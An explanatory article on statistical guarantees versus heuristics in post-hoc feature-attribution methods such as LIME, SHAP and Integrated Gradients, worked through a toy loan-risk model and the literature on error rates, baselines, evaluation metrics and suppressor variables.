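# Statistical guarantees and heuristics in explaining machine learning predictions

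## Explanation methods and the errors they can make

A machine learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. It takes inputs, or features, such as the words of an email or the pixels of a scan, and returns a prediction. Many of the most accurate models, including deep neural networks, combine so many features in such complicated ways that nobody can tell by inspecting the model why it made a given prediction. A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained model's output without changing the model. One very common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its part in a prediction.

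People use these scores to debug models and to decide whether to trust them. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a medical data set in which the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the outcome. A model that exploits the ID looks accurate in testing and fails in use, and a list of the features behind its predictions would expose the problem quickly. But the list may include a feature that the model ignores or omit one that the prediction depends on, and most methods don't quantify either risk. Statisticians have long dealt with the same problem in experiments, and their terms apply to explanations with little change.

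### A small loan model

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula, where a higher score means a higher risk of default:

risk = 19 − 0.2 × income + 0.5 × debt − 1 × years + 0 × digit

Income is in thousands a year, debt is the percentage of income spent on repayments, years is time in the current job, and digit is the last digit of the applicant's phone number. The average applicant earns 40, spends 30% on debt, has six years in the job and scores 20. The bank refuses anyone who scores above 25. One applicant earns 30, spends 50% on debt, has eight years in the job and has a phone number ending in 7. This applicant scores 30, so the bank refuses.

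This formula is too short to need an explanation method. It is useful because readers can see the right answers for themselves: the model uses three features and ignores the phone digit.

### Four ways to score a feature

**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, makes random variations on the case at hand, runs each through the model, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Variations close to the original count for more. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

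$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

Here $f$ is the original model, $x$ the case, $z$ a variation of $x$, $z'$ a simplified version of $z$ (for text, which words are present), $D$ a distance and $\sigma$ a width that the user sets. The user also caps the number of features in $g$, and the coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. With no cap, a local line fitted to the loan model's raw numbers would recover the weights exactly, because the model is already a straight line. With a cap of two, the local line would have to drop a feature that the model uses.

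**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The features are the players and the prediction is the payout. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction when only the features in the set $S$ are known. With $M$ features in all, feature $j$ receives

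$$\phi_j=\sum_{S \not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big)$$

The value $\phi_j$ is the average change in the expected score when feature $j$ is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the applicant's features one at a time. The number of possible sets of revealed features doubles with each added feature, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) puts the limit for exact computation at around ten features. Software therefore samples the sets. The popular version, Kernel SHAP, also fills in the unknown features from the training data as if they were independent of the known ones.

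For a linear model with independent features the whole sum collapses. While feature $j$ is unknown, it contributes its weight times its average, $w_j E[X_j]$. Once known, it contributes $w_j x_j$. The jump is the same whichever features came first, and the weights in the formula add up to one, so

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - E[X_j])$$

For the refused applicant, debt gets 0.5 × (50 − 30) = +10, income gets −0.2 × (30 − 40) = +2, years in the job gets −1 × (8 − 6) = −2, and the phone digit gets 0. The total is +10, exactly the gap between this applicant's 30 and the average of 20. (Lundberg and Lee print the intercept, here 19, as the starting point, which would bring the total to 29. The average prediction, which Aas, Jullum and Løland use, is the right one.)

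A theorem in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) implies that this linear formula holds even for dependent features, as long as the software draws each missing feature separately. If the software instead draws missing features to fit the known ones, a postcode that the model ignores can get a non-zero score merely because it is correlated with income. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the score is meant to describe the model or the data.

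The **gradient** is the oldest of the four methods and takes the least computation. It is the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the case in question, $\partial f/\partial x_j$. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, read its sign as the direction in which a small increase in the feature would move the prediction, and its size as the strength of the effect. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to images by displaying the size of the slope at each pixel as a saliency map. For the loan model, the gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every applicant. It ranks years in the job first, whereas SHAP ranks debt first. This is partly because the gradient depends on units. Measuring time in the job in months instead of years divides its gradient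 by twelve but leaves its SHAP value unchanged.

A slope at one point can also miss an effect altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1, and is flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although that input accounts for the entire rise. Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, adds up the slopes along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the case $x$:

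$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for half the journey and 0 for the other half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise. The scores always sum to the difference between the prediction and the prediction at the baseline, a property known as completeness. The user has to pick the baseline. For images it is often a black picture. For the loan model it might be an application full of zeros:

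| Feature | Applicant | Average | Gradient | SHAP | Integrated Gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | −0.2 | +2 | −6 |
| Debt | 50 | 30 | +0.5 | +10 | +25 |
| Years in job | 8 | 6 | −1 | −2 | −8 |
| Phone digit | 7 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Income raises the applicant's predicted risk in one column and lowers it in another. Both figures are correctly calculated, but they use different baselines. An income of 30 raises the risk compared with the average applicant's income and lowers it compared with no income. Integrated Gradients would reproduce the SHAP column exactly if it used the average applicant as its baseline.

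### When "this feature mattered" is false

People who rely on a score treat it as a claim about the model. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, imagine an oncologist who receives a treatment recommendation and a list of the genes behind it. Gene activity is highly correlated, so a method that neglects the correlations may list genes that the model never used. The oncologist may then conclude that the model has found genes that drive the cancer, when it ignores them.

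Each claim of this kind has a null hypothesis that the feature has no such effect. The null hypothesis can be true or false, and the method can report an effect or not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Null hypothesis true (no effect) | Null hypothesis false (real effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as important | False positive | True positive |
| Not reported | True negative | False negative |

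A method can do well in one column and badly in the other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested LIME on classifiers that they had trained to use at most ten features for any one case, so they knew which features the explanations should include. LIME recovered over 90% of them, a good result for the right-hand column. But they did not report a false positive rate, and their explanations could list up to ten features. If a prediction used only four features, a list of ten could include all four and score perfect recall even though the other six played no part in the prediction.

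In a statistical test, whether to report a finding depends on the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the applicant's debt figure pushes the risk score no higher than a randomly drawn debt figure would. We can test this by replacing the figure 99 times with other applicants' figures, keeping everything else the same, and rerunning the model each time. If two of the 99 reruns give a score of 30 or more, the p-value is (1 + 2)/(1 + 99) = 0.03. Burns and colleagues add one to both counts to keep the p-value valid for a finite number of draws.

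The analyst chooses a significance level in advance, conventionally 0.05, and reports the feature only if the p-value is no larger. If the null hypothesis is true, a valid test at this level produces a false positive at most 5% of the time. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, stress that this limit must hold in every situation the null hypothesis allows, including the least favourable.

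At the 0.05 level, debt is significant. The phone digit is not, since all 99 reruns return exactly 30 and the p-value is 1. If 30 of the 99 replacement incomes are as low as the applicant's or lower, the p-value for income is 0.31, so income is not significant either, even though the model certainly uses it. A large p-value is no evidence that the model ignores a feature. The null hypothesis here was also narrower than "the model ignores income", because it concerned only whether this applicant's income raised the score unusually far.

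A test's power, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the probability that it reports an effect that exists. Power is informative only alongside the false positive rate, because a method that reports every feature has perfect power.

### Testing many features

Real models have hundreds or thousands of features, so even a small false positive rate per test can produce many false positives. If we test 100 irrelevant features at the 0.05 level, and each test has a false positive rate of exactly 0.05, we expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false positives, whether or not the tests are independent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

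Suppose the model also has ten features with real effects, and the test has a power of 0.8. It finds eight of them on average. The user then receives a list of about 13 features, of which 5 are false, so about 38% of the list is wrong even though each test has a false positive rate of only 5%. What matters to the user is the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among all reported features. Some procedures keep the FDR below a chosen level.

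Attribution scores come without p-values, so their users must choose a cut-off instead, and each cut-off strikes a different balance between the two kinds of error. Take a made-up method that scores the same 110 features:

| Report features scoring above | Real features reported (of 10) | Irrelevant features reported (of 100) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
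| 2 | 7 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 9 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a method's true positive rate on the vertical axis against its false positive rate on the horizontal axis. A perfect method's curve rises straight up the left edge to the top corner. A method that guesses at random reports each feature with some probability $q$, so on average it reports a share $q$ of the relevant features and the same share of the irrelevant ones. Its two rates are therefore equal, and its curve follows the diagonal as $q$ goes from 0 to 1. An explanation method whose curve lies on the diagonal is no better than chance at identifying which features matter.

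A method can have a curve well above the diagonal and still report a poor list of features. At the second cut-off, the made-up method finds 70% of the real features at a false positive rate of only 10%, but ten of the 17 features it reports are false because irrelevant features outnumber real ones ten to one.

### What a guarantee is

A statistical guarantee is a bound on an error probability under stated assumptions. One of the tests that Burns, Thomason and Tansey propose replaces each feature once and compares the model's output before and after. They prove that the test keeps the false discovery rate at or below the level the user picks if the differences in output are independent across features. A reader can check, or at least debate, whether this condition holds. If it doesn't, the error rate may still be low, but the proof no longer applies.

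A bound must also specify the source of randomness, which in this test is the random replacement values. LIME also involves randomness, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists LIME's sampling of neighbouring inputs among the steps that make an explanation uncertain. The gradient of a trained model is deterministic. For such methods, Bilodeau and colleagues instead ask whether a user's inference from the scores would hold for every model in a given class.

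Some theorems about explanation methods are not guarantees of this kind, because they govern the arithmetic of the scores and don't limit how often someone who takes a high score to mean "this feature mattered" will be mistaken. Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP values are the only additive scores with certain properties, such as summing to the prediction. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued from similar axioms for Integrated Gradients. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and supply replacements.

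A method without a guaranteed limit on its error rate is a heuristic. Watson (2022) argues in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning* that the vast majority of explanation methods do not quantify their expected error rates. A heuristic may be right just as often as a test with a guarantee. If each selects 20 features and one in each list is a false positive, the lists are equally good, but only the test's guarantee gave an auditor reason to expect so few false positives before checking any of the features.

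## Why common explanation methods report no error rates

Watson argues that an explanation of a prediction is a causal claim, because it implies that different inputs would have changed the output. Scientists accept causal claims only after testing them, but Watson finds that the developers of the most popular explanation software don't try to test the effects it infers or measure their uncertainty. People often want an explanation because they don't trust the model, yet the model's error rate on test data is known, while the explanation's error rate usually isn't.

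### Severe tests

Watson takes his standard from the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo. Her severity principle holds that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have exposed any flaws in it.

Watson turns this into two conditions. Let the null hypothesis $H_0$ be that some effect $\mu$ is zero or negative, and the alternative $H_1$ that it is positive. A statistic $d(x)$ measures how far the data $x$ disagree with $H_0$. The test rejects $H_0$ when $d(x)$ reaches a critical value $c_\alpha$, which depends on the significance level $\alpha$. $H_0$ passes an $(\alpha, \beta)$-severe test if

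- (S1) $d(x) < c_\alpha$, and
- (S2) if $H_1$ were true, the statistic would reach $c_\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\beta$.

Here $1-\beta$ is the power of the test.

Suppose a bank buys a risk model whose formula it can't see, and wants to know whether a recent change of address raises the score. It takes a random sample of applicants, switches that entry from "no" to "yes" in each file, and averages the changes in score. Individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. With nine applicants and $\alpha = 0.05$, the average has to reach about 2.2 points for the bank to reject the null hypothesis. If the average is 1 point, S1 holds, but the test would detect a true effect of 2 points only 44% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the address change doesn't matter. With 36 applicants, the critical value drops to 1.1 points and the power against a 2-point effect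 rises to 91%, so an average of 1 point would be fairly good evidence that the true effect is smaller than 2 points.

In S2, "positive" includes effects barely above zero, which no sample of reasonable size would reliably detect. The bank must therefore add to S2 the smallest effect it cares about before it can calculate $\beta$.

If the bank wants to claim that the address matters, it needs a small $\alpha$, so that it would rarely reject the null hypothesis by chance when the address doesn't matter. A typical list of important features comes with neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$.

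Watson grants that there are exceptions. Anchors, a later method from the LIME team, looks for simple rules with a minimum level of precision. Other methods compare predictions with and without a given feature. Watson considers these a clear advance, but says they usually need a lot of extra processing and that their formal guarantees often depend on heuristic reasoning or convenient assumptions.

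### Why textbook error rates don't carry over

A significance test requires a null hypothesis, and an attribution score has no built-in one. In the loan model, an applicant who earns exactly the average income of 40 gets a SHAP value of zero for income, even though the model uses income for every applicant. "This score is zero" and "the model ignores this feature" are therefore different null hypotheses, and a user can't count errors without choosing between them.

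Users must also choose a cut-off, and many look at only the top few features. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work (*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 2022). Of these, 21 considered the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. For the loan model, even a list of the top four features has to include the phone digit.

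LIME might seem to offer a way out, since it fits a regression, and statisticians have a standard formula for the uncertainty of regression coefficients. If $Z$ is the table of inputs and $\hat\sigma^2$ the estimated variance of the noise, the variances of the coefficients are the diagonal entries of

$$\hat\sigma^2\,(Z^\top Z)^{-1}$$

The usual formula for standard errors in linear regression assumes that each outcome is a linear function of the inputs plus independent noise of constant size. But LIME fits its line to a model that usually returns the same output for the same input, so the errors in the fit come from the model's curvature rather than from noise. LIME also gives nearby points more weight, for reasons unrelated to noise. And it usually penalises large coefficients or limits their number, which introduces bias that the formula ignores. Watson cites the sampling, the weights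 and the penalties as reasons why LIME and SHAP have no easy formula for their expected error rates.

Bootstrapping, which means refitting the explanation on resampled points, can estimate the uncertainty without a formula, and some researchers have added bootstrap or Bayesian error bars to LIME and SHAP. Watson objects that resampling sacrifices much of the speed that makes the methods attractive. Resampling also addresses only part of the problem, because the user can generate as many synthetic points as they like, and a hundred times more points will make the standard error ten times smaller without making the model any more linear.

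Correlated features are another difficulty. If the sampled points resemble real applicants, there are few cases in which one of two correlated features changes without the other. In a regression on two features with correlation $\rho$, the variance of each coefficient is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be without the correlation. At $\rho = 0.95$ the variance is about ten times as large, and the standard errors about three times. Watson argues that explanations lose severity in the same way. A postcode can be a proxy for race, and an auditor who sees only the scores may not be able to tell which of the two the model used. Varying each feature separately avoids this, but it feeds the model combinations that no real applicant has.

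### A slope that changes sign

The most basic trouble with a local linear explanation is that the model may not be linear near the case. Take a model with one input, $f(x) = x^3 - x$, and explain its output at $x = 0$ by fitting a straight line to points spread evenly over a window from $-r$ to $r$. The least-squares slope is the covariance of $x$ and $f(x)$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both have mean zero in this window, so

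$$\text{slope}=\frac{E[x^4]-E[x^2]}{E[x^2]}=\frac{r^4/5}{r^2/3}-1=\frac{3r^2}{5}-1$$

| Half-width of window, $r$ | Slope | Textbook standard error, 10,000 points | Share of variance the line explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 0.0007 | 99% |
| 1.29 | 0 | 0.004 | 0% |
| 2 | +1.4 | 0.01 | 64% |

The three explanations of the same prediction are that $x$ lowers the output, has no effect on it, and raises it. The standard errors are tiny in every row because they measure only how precisely we have estimated the best line for that window. A smooth weighting like LIME's has the same problem. If the weighted points follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, the slope is $3s^2 - 1$, which also goes from negative to positive as $s$ grows.

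Each slope is calculated correctly. Moving $x$ from 0 to 0.5 lowers the output to −0.375, and moving it to 2 raises the output to 6. But someone can misread a slope if they don't know the range it covers. LIME and SHAP don't generally report that range, or how well the line fits within it. With the last column of the table, a reader would at least see the problem in the second and third rows. Watson suggests also tracking how each weight and its standard error change with the radius. If they change a lot, he advises caution with the linear explanation or, better, abandoning it.

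The user also sets the window's width. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictions?*, warn that users can adjust such settings until the explanations "look right". An analyst who expects $x$ to raise the output can widen the window until the explanation shows that it does. Even a proven error rate would no longer hold after such adjustments, since the proof would cover a procedure fixed in advance.

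### Judging by eye

Without error rates, researchers compare explanation methods in other ways. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, list several, including human ratings, removing the top features to see what happens, and checking that similar cases get similar explanations. They regard all of these as heuristics.

Researchers checked the first attribution maps for images mostly by eye. A map that highlights the dog for the label "dog" looks right, but it is wrong if the model actually recognised the lawn. A correct map would then highlight the lawn and look like a failure. Similarly, a correct explanation of the medical model that relied on patient ID numbers would have seemed absurd. Plausibility depends on what the viewer thinks the model should do, and some plausible maps depend so little on the model that they look much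 the same after its weights are randomised.

A more quantitative check is whether the scores add up to roughly the model's prediction, but this can't detect credit given to the wrong feature. In the loan example, swapping the SHAP values of debt and the phone digit would give the digit +10 and debt 0 but leave the total unchanged. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested explainers on models whose true feature contributions they could calculate. Across seven combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between how accurately an explainer predicted the output and how closely it matched the true contributions ranged from 0.2 to 1.

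### Agreement between methods

Many practitioners run several methods and compare the results. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always did this and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. To measure the disagreement, the researchers applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models for two tabular datasets, one news text dataset and one image dataset. They used six measures of agreement, including the share of top features that two methods have in common and the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones.

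On criminal justice records with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. On the news text, most pairs put fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole segments, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) scored single pixels instead, and had a correlation of 0.001.

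The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people and asked which they would rely on. Participants favoured Kernel SHAP and rarely chose the gradient multiplied by the input. Their reasons included the theory behind a method, how recent it was, and whether the result matched their intuition. The paper reports that 86% of responses involved arbitrary heuristics or no idea how to resolve disagreements, but this figure is based on only the 14 participants who said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, five had no method, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

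These figures don't measure how often any of the methods is wrong. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline and a way of perturbing inputs, among other choices. Kernel SHAP and the plain gradient calculate different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that a relevant feature can become irrelevant when the baseline changes, much as the attribution for income changed sign in the loan example.

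Suppose two methods answer the same yes-or-no question about each of 100 features and disagree on 20. Exactly one of them is wrong each time, so they make at least 20 errors between them. If they agree on all 100, they could be right about every feature or wrong about every feature. Comparing methods can therefore prove a minimum number of errors, but not the maximum that a guarantee requires. Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds consensus between explainers to a model's training objective, which lets the developer adjust how much they disagree.

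### Deletion and insertion

The two participants who wanted to measure fidelity could have chosen from many metrics. For images, the most popular are deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest with a baseline, such as black, and records the model's output as more pixels are replaced. If the explanation is good, the output should fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is a good score. Insertion starts with the baseline and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. The output should then rise quickly, so a large area is a good score.

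Both scores depend on the baseline, as the loan model illustrates. For the refused applicant, SHAP ranks the features from most to least risk-raising as debt, income, phone digit, and years in job. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline ranks them as debt, phone digit, income, and years in job. The table gives the risk score after each removal and the average of the four scores as a simple deletion score.

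| Removed features become | SHAP order | Deletion score | Integrated Gradients order | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant's values | 20, 18, 18, 20 | **19** | 20, 20, 18, 20 | 19.5 |
| Zero | 5, 11, 11, 19 | 11.5 | 5, 5, 11, 19 | **10** |

The explanation that scores best is the one that uses the same baseline as the metric. In the second row, that explanation ranks a feature the model ignores above one it uses.

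In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem on a much larger scale. They used over 15 methods to explain an image classifier's predictions on more than 2,000 images, and calculated deletion scores with a range of baselines, including noise, a single colour, and scrambled or averaged patches. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the baseline. They also proved that the baseline affects the ranking for linear models. Setting a pixel to zero changes the output by the pixel's weight times its value, so methods that rank pixels by that product, including Integrated Gradients, get the best possible deletion score. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by half the weight on average, so the plain gradient gets the best score.

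Insertion gave a steadier ranking across 11 baselines, but worryingly, this is because it mainly rewards methods for returning the model to familiar inputs in as few steps as possible. It begins with an image unlike anything in the training data, and 80% of the score accumulates while the image is still far from normal. Picard and colleagues found that the usual baselines either leave information in the image or push it far from the training data. Their own baseline, tailored to each model, improves this trade-off.

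Even with an ideal baseline, a deletion score would rate a whole ranking of features without showing which of them, or how many, were false positives. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that, without known right answers, such metrics give only a rough idea of how a method compares with others.

### Missingness bias

Removing features can also distort the explanation, because LIME and SHAP calculate their scores from the model's output on altered inputs. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a classifier that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out parts of the scan unrelated to the tumour changes the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour is still visible. LIME or SHAP could then score the blacked-out parts as evidence for the tumour, when the black squares themselves caused the change.

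Researchers call this systematic distortion missingness bias. They measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. If $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked inputs, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

If a model classifies half of all intact scans as healthy, and masking raises this to 80%, the bias is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. A bias of zero means the overall mix of predictions hasn't changed, although individual predictions may have.

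A dishonest developer can exploit the difference between real and altered inputs. Watson cites an experiment by Slack and colleagues, who used criminal justice data to build a racist classifier that passed fairness audits with both LIME and SHAP. They did this by detecting the altered inputs and hiding the prejudice on those.

Sridhar and colleagues try to correct missingness bias without retraining or redesigning the model, which many researchers have thought necessary. They add a linear adjustment to the model's raw outputs, fitted so that the prediction for a masked input matches the prediction for the intact one. They report that this consistently reduced the bias on medical images, text and tables, often by more than retraining did. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP also scored better on sufficiency, which measures how much the model's confidence drops when only the top-ranked features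 remain. But making masked and intact predictions match should reduce that drop however the features are ranked, so some of the improvement may not reflect better explanations. The new explanations also describe the adjusted model, so they are of little use to a hospital that still runs the original.

### Metrics in current use

Recent studies still rely on such metrics. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) evaluates explanations on five of them, including a faithfulness estimate between −1 and 1 that compares the explanation's feature scores with the effect of perturbing each feature. *CID* (2025) supports a new attribution method with results on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when only the top-ranked features are removed, so a large drop is good, whereas a small drop is good for sufficiency.

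The two can point in opposite directions. Imagine a model that gives the film review "great, not boring" a 0.9 probability of being positive. Suppose it gives "great" alone 0.8, "not" alone 0.3, "not boring" 0.8 and "great, boring" 0.4. One explanation picks out "great" and another picks out "not":

| Word picked out | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
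| "great" | 0.9 − 0.8 = **0.1** | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.9 − 0.4 = **0.5** |

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such reversals are possible between any two of the metrics sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output responds to perturbations. They think the requirement that an explanation reflect the model's behaviour is vague, that each metric makes it specific in a different way, and that the setting should guide the choice of metric. One of their examples is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, listing the principal reasons for the decision. A lender could use sufficiency to defend one list of reasons and comprehensiveness to defend another.

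The faithfulness score in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) is the proportion of cases in which perturbing the top-ranked feature moves the prediction more than perturbing the bottom-ranked one. Like an error rate, it is a proportion, but it ignores false positives among the features ranked in between. For a model with 110 features, of which only ten matter, an explanation scores 100% if it always ranks one of those ten first and an irrelevant feature last, even if the 20 features ranked after the first are all false positives.

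## Deciding what an explanation claims

Whether an explanation method is right to score a feature as important depends on what "important" means, so counting the method's false positives requires a definition. The word might mean that the model's output depends on the feature, that the feature is related to the real outcome, or that the feature improves a prediction based on the other features.

### One score, three readings

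Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show this with just two features. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) The outcome $y$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. One instrument measures it with some noise $\eta$, and another picks up only the noise:

$$x_1 = y + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Let $y$ be $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $x_1 = y + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $\eta$ is standard normal and independent of $y$. The model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ predicts perfectly, because $y + \eta - \eta = y$. With $x_1$ alone, one could guess the sign of $y$ correctly 84% of the time, but with $x_2$ alone, one could do no better than a coin toss. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it is unrelated to the outcome on its own but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

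The model is linear, so the SHAP formula from the loan example applies. The weights are 1 and −1 and both features average zero, which gives

$$\phi_1 = 1 \times (x_1 - 0) = x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = -1 \times (x_2 - 0) = -x_2$$

Suppose $y = 1$ and the noise happens to be −2. Then $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = -2$, so $x_1$ scores −1 and $x_2$ scores +2. The scores add up to the prediction of 1, as they should, and the larger one belongs to the feature that contains only noise. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the user reads it:

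| Reading of the score | True of $x_2$? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output depends on $x_2$ | Yes | With $x_1$ fixed, raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output by 1 |
| $x_2$ is associated with $y$ | No | The noise is independent of $y$ |
| $x_2$ helps to predict $y$ once $x_1$ is known | Yes | Accuracy rises from 84% to 100% |

The same SHAP score would therefore count as a false positive or not, depending on which row a study used as the claim.

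The same is true of permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much worse the predictions become. If we shuffle $x_2$, the model returns $y + \eta - \eta'$, where $\eta'$ is the noise from some other case, and the sign is right only 76% of the time. This is worse than using $x_1$ alone, because the shuffled feature adds new noise without removing the old. Permutation importance correctly shows that the model relies on $x_2$, but it would mislead anyone looking for features related to $y$.

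Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease whose prevalence is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a good model may correct for age, which makes age a suppressor. They say suppressors are widespread in real data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) is more cautious, and says the effect of suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

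### Claims about the model and claims about the data

Watson imagines a patient, Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease even though he has no obvious symptoms. If Jack asks why, he might mean what about the model led to this diagnosis, or what about his body makes it true. An answer to the first question is a claim about the model, and an answer to the second is a claim about the data and the biology behind them.

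Claims about the model are much easier to check. Anyone who can run the model can change only Jack's recorded heart rate and see what happens to the diagnosis. Nobody can run the same test on Jack himself, because his heart rate may be a stand-in for some mechanism that nobody measured, and changing it might also change his blood pressure.

Watson uses this distinction to settle a dispute about how to measure importance. Marginal importance changes a feature without regard to the others, as permutation does. Conditional importance takes the other features as known and asks what this one adds. Aas, Jullum and Løland, among others, had proposed versions of SHAP that respect the dependence between features, while Janzing and colleagues defended the original version, which ignores it. Watson thinks both sides are right because they are answering different questions. He writes the two null hypotheses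 as

$$H_0^{m}: X_j \perp \{Y, X_{-j}\} \qquad\qquad H_0^{c}: X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$$

Here $\perp$ means "is independent of", the bar means "given", and $X_{-j}$ is all the features except $X_j$. The marginal hypothesis $H_0^m$ is the stronger of the two because a feature that is independent of everything else also adds no information to the other features.

If Jack suspects that the model misdiagnosed him because of his race, Watson recommends a marginal measure, because Jack's question is about what the model has learned. If his doctor trusts the model and thinks it has found an unknown marker of the disease, Watson recommends a conditional measure.

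The suppressor shows that these recommendations need some care. It violates both null hypotheses, because $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$ and, once $x_1$ is known, $x_2$ reveals $y$ exactly. A doctor who found $x_2$ with a perfect conditional test would have found something useful for diagnosis but no marker of the disease. The claim that $x_2$ is unrelated to $y$ is a separate null hypothesis, $X_j \perp Y$. (It is confusing that statisticians also call this kind of independence "marginal".)

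A model can also rely on a feature for which the conditional null hypothesis is true. If a bank records each applicant's income twice, in pounds and in pence, neither entry adds information about default once the other is known. The null hypothesis is therefore true of both, even if income is an excellent predictor of default and the model relies on one of the entries.

Watson's marginal hypothesis also isn't quite what an auditor needs, because it is about the outcome $Y$ and not the model $f$. If postcode is correlated with income, the hypothesis is false even if the model ignores postcode. An auditor's null hypothesis should be about $f$, for example that changing $x_j$ alone never changes $f(x)$.

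A well-known objection to changing one feature and nothing else is that it can produce impossible inputs. Watson cites Hooker and Mentch's example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model give predictions for pregnant men. If it predicts poorly for them, pregnancy status gets a high importance score, even if it is unrelated to the outcome. The score does describe the model's behavior, but only on patients it will never be given. An auditor can still claim that the output depends on pregnancy status, but should specify the inputs for which this is true.

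### Two kinds of Shapley value

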